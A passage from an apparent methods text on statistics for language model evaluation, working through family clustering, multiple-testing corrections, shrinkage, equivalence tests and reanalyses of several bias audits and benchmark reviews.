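| ARC (science questions) | 52% | 71% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 44% | 67% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA | 32% | 50% | 58% |

Averaging the scores of the five models with the most similar designs predicts a model's score almost as well as the forest does. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from recognising model families. LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers, but one internal width is 11,008 in the first and 14,336 in the second, and fine-tuned copies normally keep these numbers. A method trained on some copies of Mistral 7B can therefore predict the scores of others without learning how width affects scores. Testing the predictions on families left out of the training data would show how much of the accuracy depends on recognising families.

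Size and release date were the most important predictors in the forest. Wang and colleagues interpret release date partly as a proxy for training data, which grew from about 1 trillion tokens (word pieces) for the first LLaMA to about 15 trillion for the latest models. A predictor's importance is how much its splits reduce the squared error. This measure doesn't show whether the predictor raises or lowers the outcome, it has no standard error, and its split among collinear predictors is somewhat arbitrary.

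Among the design features, the number of layers mattered most for reasoning benchmarks, and the width of the feed-forward block in each layer mattered most for mathematics and factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on models from official providers, which reduced the share of LLaMA-based models to 27%. The pattern held on every benchmark except MMLU.

They also removed layers 21 to 29 from LLaMA 2 7B. Scores fell clearly on the reasoning benchmarks but hardly at all on MMLU and TruthfulQA. This experiment is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers directly changed the number of layers. But a model that loses nine layers after training differs from one trained with fewer layers, which could adapt to having fewer.

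### Analysing the data by family

The 20-model example can show how to estimate the effect of size when models are related. Suppose that each of the five families contains four models, each twice as large as the one before. A regression with a term for each family compares sizes only within families. These terms absorb openness, just as model terms would, so this regression can say nothing about open and closed models. The average gain per doubling in each family is:

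| Family | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per doubling | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The overall estimate is 4 points per doubling of model size. If models scatter around their own family's line as widely as in the earlier example, a regression that allows for family averages but otherwise treats models as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 and p = .02. That p-value is valid only if doubling the size has the same effect in every family. Using the five family slopes as the data instead gives a standard error of 2.0 and p = .12 on 4 degrees of freedom. Clustering standard errors by family is also meant to account for variation in the effect between families, but with five clusters the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives far too many false positives.

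With whole families as the clusters, the wild cluster bootstrap gives p = .0625, the lowest value it can give with five clusters.

The estimate depends heavily on family E. It stays between 4.2 and 4.8 points when A, B, C or D is left out individually, but falls to 2.0 without E. The four remaining families agree closely, with a standard error of 0.4. The data therefore support a gain of about 2 points per doubling in four families and 12 in E, where the larger gain is unexplained. Reporting these two figures is more useful than reporting the average of 4. Yang and Chen found a similar dependence in six families of larger instruction-tuned models. The lowest correlation between siblings was 0.42, and leaving out one family raised it to 0.705.

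The analyst also has to decide what counts as a family. If families are defined by contributor, two people's fine-tuned copies of the same Llama model are separated, although the copies share nearly all of their training. Grouping by base model keeps those copies together but separates two base models that one company trained on similar data. The broader group is usually safer, but it leaves fewer clusters. A merged model can belong to two families, and the simplest solution is to rerun the regression without merged models and check whether the result changes.

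## Bias audits that test many categories at once

Even with correct standard errors, an audit that estimates a separate effect for each bias category will often produce some significant results by chance. Suppose a model treats every group alike and an auditor runs 12 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, and the expected number is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. If the tests share a reference group, such as white applicants, the chance of at least one is usually lower, as in the simulation of four equal models.

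### Three corrections applied to twelve p-values

A hypothetical audit of twelve bias categories produces these p-values: .001, .0043, .012, .021, .04, .049, .11, .2, .35, .5, .7 and .9. Six are below .05.

The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, here 12, and compares every p-value with the result, .0042. Only .001 is below this threshold, and .0043 is slightly above it.

Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each success:

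1. Compare the smallest p-value with .05/12 = .0042. It passes.
2. Compare the next with .05/11 = .0045, because eleven tests remain. The .0043 passes.
3. Compare the next with .05/10 = .0050. The .012 fails, so the procedure stops and everything from here on is non-significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the p-value at rank k with a threshold of k × .05/12. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones. Here the largest such p-value is .012, which is below 3 × .05/12 = .0125, so three results are significant.

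| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | .0042 (pass) | .0042 (pass) | .0042 (pass) |
| 2 | .0043 | .0042 | .0045 (pass) | .0083 (pass) |
| 3 | .012 | .0042 | .0050 | .0125 (pass) |
| 4 | .021 | .0042 | .0056 | .0167 |
| 5 | .04 | .0042 | .0063 | .0208 |
| 6 | .049 | .0042 | .0071 | .0250 |

Benjamini-Hochberg counts the largest p-value that meets its own threshold, and every smaller p-value, as significant, so a result can be significant despite missing its own threshold. If the third and fourth p-values were .013 and .016, the third would miss its threshold, but all four would be significant because .016 is below the fourth threshold, .0167.

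If no category had any bias, a cut-off of .012 would produce 12 × .012 = 0.144 false positives on average. Three results are at or below that cut-off, and 0.144/3 is 4.8%. A cut-off of .049 would produce 0.588 false positives on average, and six results are at or below it, which gives 9.8%. The procedure uses the largest cut-off that keeps this ratio at or below 5%.

### What each correction guarantees

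Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests, at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. For Bonferroni, at most twelve tests have no real effect, and each of those has a .05/12 chance of coming out significant. The chance that at least one does can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%.

Suppose that eight of the twelve categories have no bias. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these eight, at least eight tests remain, so the threshold is at most .05/8. The chance that any of the eight p-values falls below .05/8 is at most 5%. Holm's procedure therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, and it never yields fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except that it is easier to calculate by hand.

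Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This rate is an average over many audits, so the share in a single audit can exceed 5%. If one of the three findings above is false, the share is 33%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any correlation, but it divides the thresholds for twelve tests by 3.1 and would leave only one of the three findings.

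The choice should depend on what happens after a false positive. A regulator that publicly accuses a company of bias against a particular group needs family-wise control, since one wrong accusation is serious. A developer choosing categories to investigate further can accept a few false leads. Family-wise control also needs more data. With twelve tests, a Bonferroni correction requires about 75% more data to keep 80% power.

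### Which tests belong to one family

Every correction depends on the family, the set of tests it covers. An audit of eight models on nine categories could have one family of 72 tests, eight families of nine, or nine families of eight. Using three metrics makes 216 tests. The smallest p-value has to be below .0056 in a family of nine but below .00023 in a family of 216.

A sensible rule is to put two tests in the same family if a significant result in either would support the same claim. If the audit will conclude that language models are biased whenever any model shows any effect on any metric, all 216 tests belong in one family. If the audit gives a separate verdict on each of eight products, treating each product's nine categories as a separate family is defensible, although about one unbiased product in twenty will still have a false positive.

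Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, corrected for multiple testing only within each experiment, because each addressed a different research question. That follows the rule as long as no conclusion relies on whichever experiment happened to succeed. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, used Chilean names to test whether the name in a request changes the advice a model gives. Their audit covered nine subject areas, three models and several metrics, and the effects were strongest in advice about employment. Abeliuk and colleagues call such patterns descriptive evidence because they controlled false discoveries within each comparison of word use but not jointly across areas, models and metrics. They also recommend choosing metrics in advance, so that researchers can't report only the significant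 ones.

Auditors can avoid much of the problem by naming one primary test before they collect data. That test needs no correction, and the others become secondary. The family of tests being corrected has to include any that the auditor ran but did not report, and readers usually can't check whether it does.

### Shrinkage instead of correction

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg change which effects count as significant but don't change the estimates. In *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) propose fitting all the effects in one multilevel model, which shrinks the estimates towards each other, as *HiBayES* does for tasks. This moves the extreme estimates that would have become false positives closer to the average. Gelman and colleagues argue that this deals with multiple comparisons and also gives more efficient estimates,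 particularly when the groups differ little.

Suppose that each of the twelve bias effects has a standard error of 1 point. The effect with p = .001 is then 3.3 points. In a simple version of the model, the true effects vary around zero with a variance that the analyst estimates from the data. The average squared estimate is 3.7, and subtracting the 1 due to noise gives an estimated variance of 2.7 for the true effects. The model then multiplies each estimate by 2.7/3.7 = 0.73, which shrinks the largest effect to 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 4.1. Four of the twelve intervals exclude zero, the fourth only barely.

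The result would be much stricter if the true effects varied less. With a variance of only 0.25, the multiplier would be 0.2, the largest effect would shrink to 0.7 points, and no interval would exclude zero. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) makes the general point that when true effects are small compared with the noise, a Bayesian analysis almost never supports a confident claim, whereas an ordinary test still does so 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the prior and the model of the data are correct.

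The assumption that effects follow a bell-shaped distribution is a weakness in bias audits. If a model is severely biased against one group and treats the other eleven fairly, the distribution fits badly, and shrinkage makes that bias look smaller. Ogle et al. (2019) note that ecologists using hierarchical Bayesian models lack a clear procedure for multiple tests, although partial pooling may make the problem minor.

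Shrinkage applies only to terms that the regression treats as random. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements about research, cites Gelman and colleagues as a reason to skip correction for multiple testing. Its random effects shrink differences between participants and between the scientific conclusions they read, but not comparisons that enter the regression as fixed effects. An audit of twelve categories that relies on shrinkage instead of correction therefore has to treat the category effects as random, because a random intercept for each model doesn't shrink them.

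Shrinkage also can't account for analyses left out of the regression. Gelman (2014, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*) admitted that he now spent a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. He pointed to later work on how analysts' choices create them even when nobody is deliberately searching for a significant result.

### Five significant results in 720 tests

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told four 2024 models to answer questions as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. Each model answered 100 MMLU questions in each of 18 subjects. They compared ten pairs of personas, one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for type of migrant. That made 720 tests (10 pairs × 4 models × 18 subjects), of which 5 were significant before correction and 2 afterwards.

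If personas had no effect and every test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, we would expect 720 × .05 = 36 false positives, far more than five. If the tests were also independent, the count would typically be within about 6 of 36.

The likely explanation is that the tests had a false positive rate much lower than 5%. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are five such questions and all favour the same persona, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .0625, so a significant result requires at least six. The models ran at a low temperature and mostly gave the same answers under every persona, so many tests probably had little or no chance of reaching significance.

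The 5 results are therefore no evidence of a systematic effect, but the other 715 are weak evidence of equal performance. Suppose that changing the persona changes whether 10 answers in 100 are correct. The standard error of the difference is then √10/100, or 3.2 points, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 8.9 points. Pooling the 18 subjects would reduce the number of tests to 40 and the smallest detectable difference to about 2.1 points. Pooling would miss effects that run in opposite directions in different subjects, but it is suited to testing whether a persona makes a model generally less accurate.

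Sorokovikova and colleagues also applied the correction within small families of tests. They counted the pairs in each persona group separately, and said that an experiment comparing only men with women needed no correction. On that reading, the multiplier is 1 for sex, 3 for migrant type and 6 for ethnicity, and the correction does not account for repeating the tests over 72 combinations of model and subject. There would be 216 families, and if each had the full 5% error rate, about 11 would contain false positives. Treating all 720 tests as a single family would require p < .05/720 = .00007 for each test.

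The same study asked the models what salary a person should request in a job negotiation. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, when 20 would be expected by chance. By the ratio that Benjamini-Hochberg uses, about 20/111 = 18% of these could be false positives, so most are probably real differences. However, each comparison used 30 repeated answers to a single wording per persona, so these are differences between particular prompts.

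### Two corrections that keep different findings

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck*, examined how models explain success and failure. A prompt might say that a person of a given nationality won a mathematics competition, and the model chose between effort, ability, an easy task and luck. The score was:

d = (probability of effort + probability of ability) − (probability of task difficulty + probability of luck)

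A positive d means the model favours explanations within the person. The study tested whether d differed from zero for each group, scenario and outcome, and applied two corrections. The table shows the published counts summed for each model.

| Model | Tests | p < .05 uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1,080 | 868 | 858 | 699 |
| Qwen 32B | 1,080 | 866 | 859 | 705 |
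| Llama 3.3 70B | 780 | 678 | 674 | 611 |
| Total | 2,940 | 2,412 | 2,391 | 2,015 |

Benjamini-Hochberg removes 21 findings and Holm removes 397 because their thresholds adapt differently. In the family of 600 nationality tests for Aya, 472 passed Benjamini-Hochberg, so the cut-off was 472 × .05/600 = .039, close to the original .05. Under Holm, 372 passed and 228 remained, so the next p-value had to be below .05/228 = .0002.

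On average, up to 5% of the 472 Benjamini-Hochberg findings, or about 24, may be false. For the 372 Holm findings, the chance that even one is false is at most 5%. Raj and colleagues base their claims mainly on Benjamini-Hochberg and use Holm as a stricter check, which is reasonable for a broad survey of bias.

The tests compare each group's score with zero rather than with another group's score, so neither count is the number of biases. A model that attributed everybody's success to effort would have a d well above zero for every group, and every test would be significant even though the model treated the groups identically. Testing for bias requires comparing d between groups and correcting for the number of comparisons.

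Including tests with obvious results can also make Benjamini-Hochberg less strict for the others. If the auditor of the twelve categories added twelve checks that were certain to be significant, the p-value of .021 would move from rank 4 of 12 to rank 16 of 24. Its threshold would rise from .0167 to .0333, and the result would be significant.

Correcting for multiple tests also does little to filter out negligible effects when samples are very large. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability*, asked eleven models, acting as landlords, how likely they would be to invite various applicants to view a property. For each model, they estimated 13 effects from up to 409,600 answers. Of the 143 coefficients, 102 were significant at .05, compared with about 7 expected by chance. For one model, Qwen3 14B with instruction tuning, eight effects were significant although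 all eight rounded to 0.00 on a five-point scale.

### A bias that changes direction with the question format

Earlier audits disagree about whether language models favour or penalise women and ethnic minorities, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that the format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 templates for appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and made eight versions of each to cover four races and two genders, signalled only by name. Fourteen models rated the 600 appeals one at a time from 1 to 5. When shown groups of appeals side by side, the models also ranked them and divided $10,000 among them. The data had 89,040 rows, or 6,360 per model.

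| Compared with white claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Models favoured minority claimants when rating them individually, but placed Asian claimants lower when ranking them beside others. No other group had a significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other. The effects are small. A gap of 0.067 positions means losing one place in every fifteen rankings. The interval for the ranking penalty implies a p-value of about .008. There are eight tests, with three race comparisons and one gender comparison in each format, so the penalty remains significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction but not under Bonferroni, whose threshold is .00625.

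Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent groups, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the median model gave everybody the same amount every time. In disguised groups, the appeals also described different situations, and the average race gap rose from $36 to $121. These figures average the models' absolute gaps, so chance can inflate them because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If single allocations varied by about $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race, 120 groups of appeals would produce an average absolute gap of roughly $100 without any bias. Equal splits don't have this noise, so it may explain part of the increase.

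The regressions had no random slope for race, so the intervals apply only to these fourteen models.

### Thirty-six comparisons fixed in advance

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They attached the same 40 names that Lukk had used to 12 base profiles per field. Five models from 2026 rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up experiments. Before collecting data, they fixed a main family of 36 comparisons (3 fields × 4 groups × 3 formats), which they corrected with Benjamini-Hochberg. The groups were Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants.

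None of the 36 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The primary test compared the effect of a Black name in hiring between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one.

The choice of test family affected the result. In lending, Black applicants received ratings 0.045 points higher than white applicants, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about .002. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of .0014 for 36 tests, and the effect evidently did not survive the Benjamini-Hochberg correction either. If the 12 lending tests had been their own family, the Bonferroni threshold would have been .0042 and the effect would have survived. A family of 36 was a reasonable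 choice because the question was whether the pattern appears anywhere, and the researchers chose it before seeing the data. But the finding that no effect survived applies to that family, and a lender interested only in lending could fairly reach a different conclusion.

The researchers also reran Lukk's original aid requests on the five new models. The table gives the published and new estimates, with 95% intervals for the new ones.

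| Field and format | Group | Published by Lukk | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid, rating | Black | +0.090 | +0.193 (−0.133 to 0.544) |
| Aid, ranking | Asian | −0.067 | −0.064 (−0.173 to 0.044) |
| Hiring, rating | Black | – | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) |
| Hiring, ranking | Black | – | +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) |
| Lending, rating | Black | – | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) |
| Triage, rating | Black | – | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) |

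Both results on the aid requests have the same sign as the published values, but their intervals include both those values and zero, so they neither confirm nor contradict the original findings.

### Equivalence tests and planted disparities

A non-significant test is not evidence that bias is absent, because a small or noisy study would give the same result whether or not there was bias. To show that an effect is small, the auditor can choose a margin in advance, the largest effect to be treated as unimportant, and test whether the true effect lies inside it. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both of these must exceed 1.645:

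(estimate + margin) / SE and (margin − estimate) / SE

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −margin and +margin. Noise makes the test harder to pass, so low statistical power alone can't produce false reassurance.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, from Lukk's published effects for Black applicants in hiring.

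| Format | Estimate | SE | 90% interval | Margin | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 | 0.023 | 0.009 to 0.084 | 0.090 | .029 |
| Ranking, first sample | +0.03 | 0.090 | −0.12 to 0.17 | 0.067 | .325 |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 | 0.027 | −0.036 to 0.052 | 0.067 | .013 |

The ratings show that an effect can differ from zero and still pass an equivalence test. Before correction, the advantage is significant (p ≈ .04), and it is also significantly smaller than 0.090. "Equivalent" here means smaller than the published effect, so the test doesn't determine whether an advantage of 0.047 points matters.

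The first ranking sample was too small to rule anything out. The researchers disclose that they collected 12,000 more ranked positions and repeated the test after seeing this result. Testing twice gives two chances to falsely claim equivalence, but doubling the p-value to .026 would correct for this and still leave it below .05.

A more serious limitation is that the ranking margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the equivalence test compares Black with white applicants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test shows that Black job applicants don't face a penalty as large as the one Asian aid claimants faced, but it doesn't rule out such a penalty for Asian job applicants.

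The result is clearer for the yes-or-no decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants for interview overall, and the gap in that share between Black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The interval excludes a gap of even one percentage point for these five models and these applications.

As another check on sensitivity, the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and analysed them in the usual way.

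| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, so the analysis can detect bias. But the intervals for the two smallest disparities include zero, and Vohra and Ravikiran say the disputed effects are about this size. In the lending and triage rankings, the smallest detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both well above the published penalty of 0.067, so the study could have missed a penalty of that size there.

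### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their significance results suggest. One reports a significant rating advantage for Black names, and the other reports that nothing survived correction. Lukk's rating effect was 0.090 and the hiring effect was 0.047, each with a standard error of 0.023. The difference is 0.043, with a standard error of √(0.023² + 0.023²) = 0.033 and p = .19. The same comparison for lending gives a p of about .10. Only triage clearly differs from Lukk's aid result, with a gap of 0.087 and p = .0004.

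The studies therefore mostly agree that Black applicants have a small advantage in ratings, except in triage, and that there is no detectable effect in rankings. They leave open whether Asian applicants face a ranking penalty outside charitable aid. That penalty was the main evidence for a reversal, and the second study had little power to detect it.

The studies also differ in whether they allowed ties. Lukk's instructions asked for a strict order and treated ties as invalid, while Vohra and Ravikiran permitted ties and suggest that forcing an order may have caused part of the original reversal. Forced ordering seems unlikely to explain much in disguised groups, where ties were very rare in both studies. Counting the tied answers as zero differences changed Lukk's Asian estimate only from 0.067 to 0.065.

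The new evidence is stronger on Lukk's suggestion that models treat claimants equally in transparent comparisons because they recognise a test of bias. In the second study, models tied every set of applications that differed only in names associated with different races, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Models may treat near-identical applications alike whatever the difference, so ties in a transparent comparison are weak evidence of how models treat race.

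Vohra and Ravikiran list several limits. Names are a weak signal of race and also suggest social class. Each field has only twelve profiles, and results for five models don't extend to models in general. Most runs had reasoning switched off, and the equivalence tests don't account for variation between repeated runs.

They also found a mistake in one of their own follow-up experiments. Under a reworded instruction, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than white applicants, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. That difference would remain significant after correction for thousands of tests, but such corrections guard against chance findings, not confounding. The schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect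 of the rewording was −0.01.

### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

A claim that two models or groups differ needs a test of the interaction, but audits often make that claim because one result is significant and the other isn't. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 both rated Black applicants 0.04 standard deviations higher than white ones. Only the effect for Kimi K3 was significant, because its interval was narrower (0.01 to 0.07, compared with −0.01 to 0.10).

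If the two estimates are independent, the test divides their difference by its standard error:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The difference between GPT-5.6 Terra (0.07, SE 0.031) and Sonnet 5 (0.04, SE 0.028) has z = 0.03/0.042 = 0.7 and p = .47. The largest difference is between Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.01, SE 0.015), with z = 2.3 and p = .02. Five models make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is .005. Since .02 is above that threshold, there is no good evidence that any two of the models differ. When two models answer the same items, a regression with an interaction term can account for the correlation between their estimates.

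A claim that an effect differs between conditions also needs a test of the difference. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning switched on, the rating advantage fell from 0.075 (0.012 to 0.138) to 0.009 (−0.071 to 0.088). They say that reasoning weakens the effect, though they call the rerun exploratory. The drop of 0.066 has a standard error of about 0.052, so it is not statistically significant (p = .20).

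Large differences in sample size can also complicate comparisons between models and people. In the landlord experiment by Weeber and colleagues, electricians scored 0.09 points lower than civil engineers both among human participants and in the base version of Qwen3 8B, but the effect was statistically significant only for the model.

Sometimes the correct test supports the original conclusion. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models rate how well job advertisements suited male and female candidates. Advertisements with words such as "supportive" scored higher than those with words such as "competitive", by 0.82 points for women (p = .00007) and 0.26 points for men (p = .23). Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the wording didn't affect men's scores and that this reveals a gender bias. They measure each shift with a rank correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of scores overlap completely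 and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With 120 scores per set, the standard error is about 0.075 for each correlation and 0.106 for the difference between them.

| Analysis | Women | Men | Difference | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | .309 | .118 | .191 | .07 |
| Model averages removed | .448 | .156 | .292 | .006 |

Removing the model averages makes the gender difference fairly convincing. It also weakens the claim that men were unaffected, since their shift has p = .04 before correction. Both p-values for the difference are approximate, because the 120 scores come from six models that all rated the same 20 advertisements.

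Two separate tests establish that two models differ when both effects are significant and have opposite signs. Abeliuk and colleagues found that employment advice from GPT-4o mini was more positive in tone for people with high-status names (d = 0.48, p < .001), while advice from Qwen 2.5 was more positive for people with low-status names (d = −0.37, p < .001).

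## Reviews and reanalyses of published evaluations

Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran published an interval for almost every effect, so readers can check how far their findings disagree. Most papers that introduce a benchmark give readers much less information for such checks. Reviews show how often researchers report uncertainty, and reanalyses show how much conclusions depend on choices that researchers rarely disclose.

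### How many benchmark papers report uncertainty

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and 29 experts made the final selection. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

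Most papers had one main reviewer. Two reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing on 76% of papers. The average covers 30 questions, some of them hard to judge, such as whether experts dispute the definition of a skill. Reviewers may have agreed more often on whether a paper contained a statistical test, but the 16% figure for such tests is still approximate.

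The count is also generous, because any uncertainty estimate qualified, whether or not it suited the paper's claim. For example, Bean and colleagues credit the paper behind GSM8K with reporting standard deviations over several runs. Those standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which were the same in every run. Miller's formulas include that uncertainty but assume that the questions are a random draw, and only 7.0% of the papers chose their items purely at random. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. A standard error can't correct for unrepresentative questions. For instance, AIME problems use numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so Bean and colleagues warn that scores on the exam would not predict performance on larger numbers.

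The review ends in 2024, the year of Miller's paper, and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so it can't show whether practice has improved. A more recent survey by Messing covers ten benchmarks, too few to estimate how common a practice is across the field. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, gave intervals that account for the choice of items. None of the ten measured how much of the variation came from prompt wording, sampling temperature or interactions.

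### Twenty-four analyses of the same data

A p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Messing links violations of this assumption in model evaluations to two earlier works. Simmons and colleagues (2011) showed that psychologists who try several defensible analyses and report only one that gives a significant result get far more than 5% false positives. Gelman and Loken (2013) pointed out that even when the analyst runs only one test, the reported p-value is too small if different data would have led the analyst to choose a different test.

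An evaluator testing whether models treat two groups differently might have answers to three prompts and two ways of scoring them, strict and lenient. The evaluator could keep all the models, leave out those that often refuse, leave out the smallest, or keep one per developer. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible analyses, all easy to defend. If the models treat the groups the same, the chance that at least one analysis finds a significant difference depends on how strongly the 24 results are correlated.

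| Correlation between results | Chance of at least one p < .05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 24% |

Analyses of the same answers usually have highly correlated results, so the last row is probably the most realistic. The rate in that row is still almost five times the nominal rate. Deciding whether to adjust for a covariate, such as answer length, doubles the number of analyses to 48.

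The choice of reference category can also change which results look significant. Suppose groups A, B and C score 50, 53 and 56, each with an independent standard error of 1.2. With A as the reference, the coefficient for C is 6 points (p = .0004). With B as the reference, the coefficients for A and C are −3 and +3, both with p = .08, and a reader who looks only at the coefficients would conclude that the groups don't differ. The joint test of all three groups gives p = .002 with either reference, so it is the better basis for a claim that the groups differ.

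Readers can judge such choices only if they know about them. If Messing had not disclosed leaving out a fifth MMLU prompt, the small share of variance due to prompt wording would have looked like a finding about prompts in general.

### Conclusions that depend on the annotating model

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices matter when social scientists use language models to label texts. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind researchers might examine. Each test followed the same steps:

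1. Take texts that people have already labelled, such as sentences from British party manifestos marked as economically left-wing or right-wing.
2. Split them into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour.
3. Use logistic regression to test whether the share of right-wing sentences differs between the groups.
4. Replace the human labels with a language model's labels and repeat the test.
5. Count the new conclusion as wrong if it gains or loses significance, or if both results are significant but in opposite directions.

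The study used 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, for a total of 1.4 million regressions. The table shows results for some of the models, along with labels assigned at random.

| Source of labels | False positive | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
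| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those for which they showed one. The overall figure weights the two sets equally, so the 31% for GPT-4o is an average of two error rates, not a share of all hypotheses. The models are from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors.

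High accuracy doesn't guarantee correct conclusions, because a few errors concentrated in one group can create a false difference between groups. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 Conservative and 2,000 Labour sentences, and half of each party's sentences are right-wing. A model labels every Labour sentence correctly but wrongly marks 100 left-wing Conservative sentences as right-wing. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but its labels show a false 5-point gap between the parties (p = .002). In one real task, Baumann and colleagues found a model and prompt that scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

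Errors were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above .05, the models' labels gave a significant result almost 70% of the time. Part of this peak arises because the study treats the human-label result as the truth. A p-value of .049 counts as a real difference and .051 as none, so a tiny change in the labels can produce an error. But random labelling mistakes would blur the difference between groups and make fewer than half of these results significant. The higher rate suggests that the models' mistakes were related to the groups being compared.

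Researchers who use model labels normally don't have the p-value from human labels, only the one from the model labels. False findings were also most common when that p-value was close to .05, so a borderline result needs extra checking. Even a very small p-value didn't guarantee a correct finding, because systematic labelling errors don't shrink as the number of texts grows.

For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, a researcher who wanted a significant difference could get one by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. The figure is high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations to choose from, but it was still 70% with only the seven best models.

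Baumann and colleagues ran an OLS regression with terms for each task and model to find out what predicts wrong conclusions. Prompt features accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, which they present as evidence that careful prompting offers little protection. However, R-squared was only .154, and the prompt features covered only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was, so the regression provides little evidence about the effect of exact wording.

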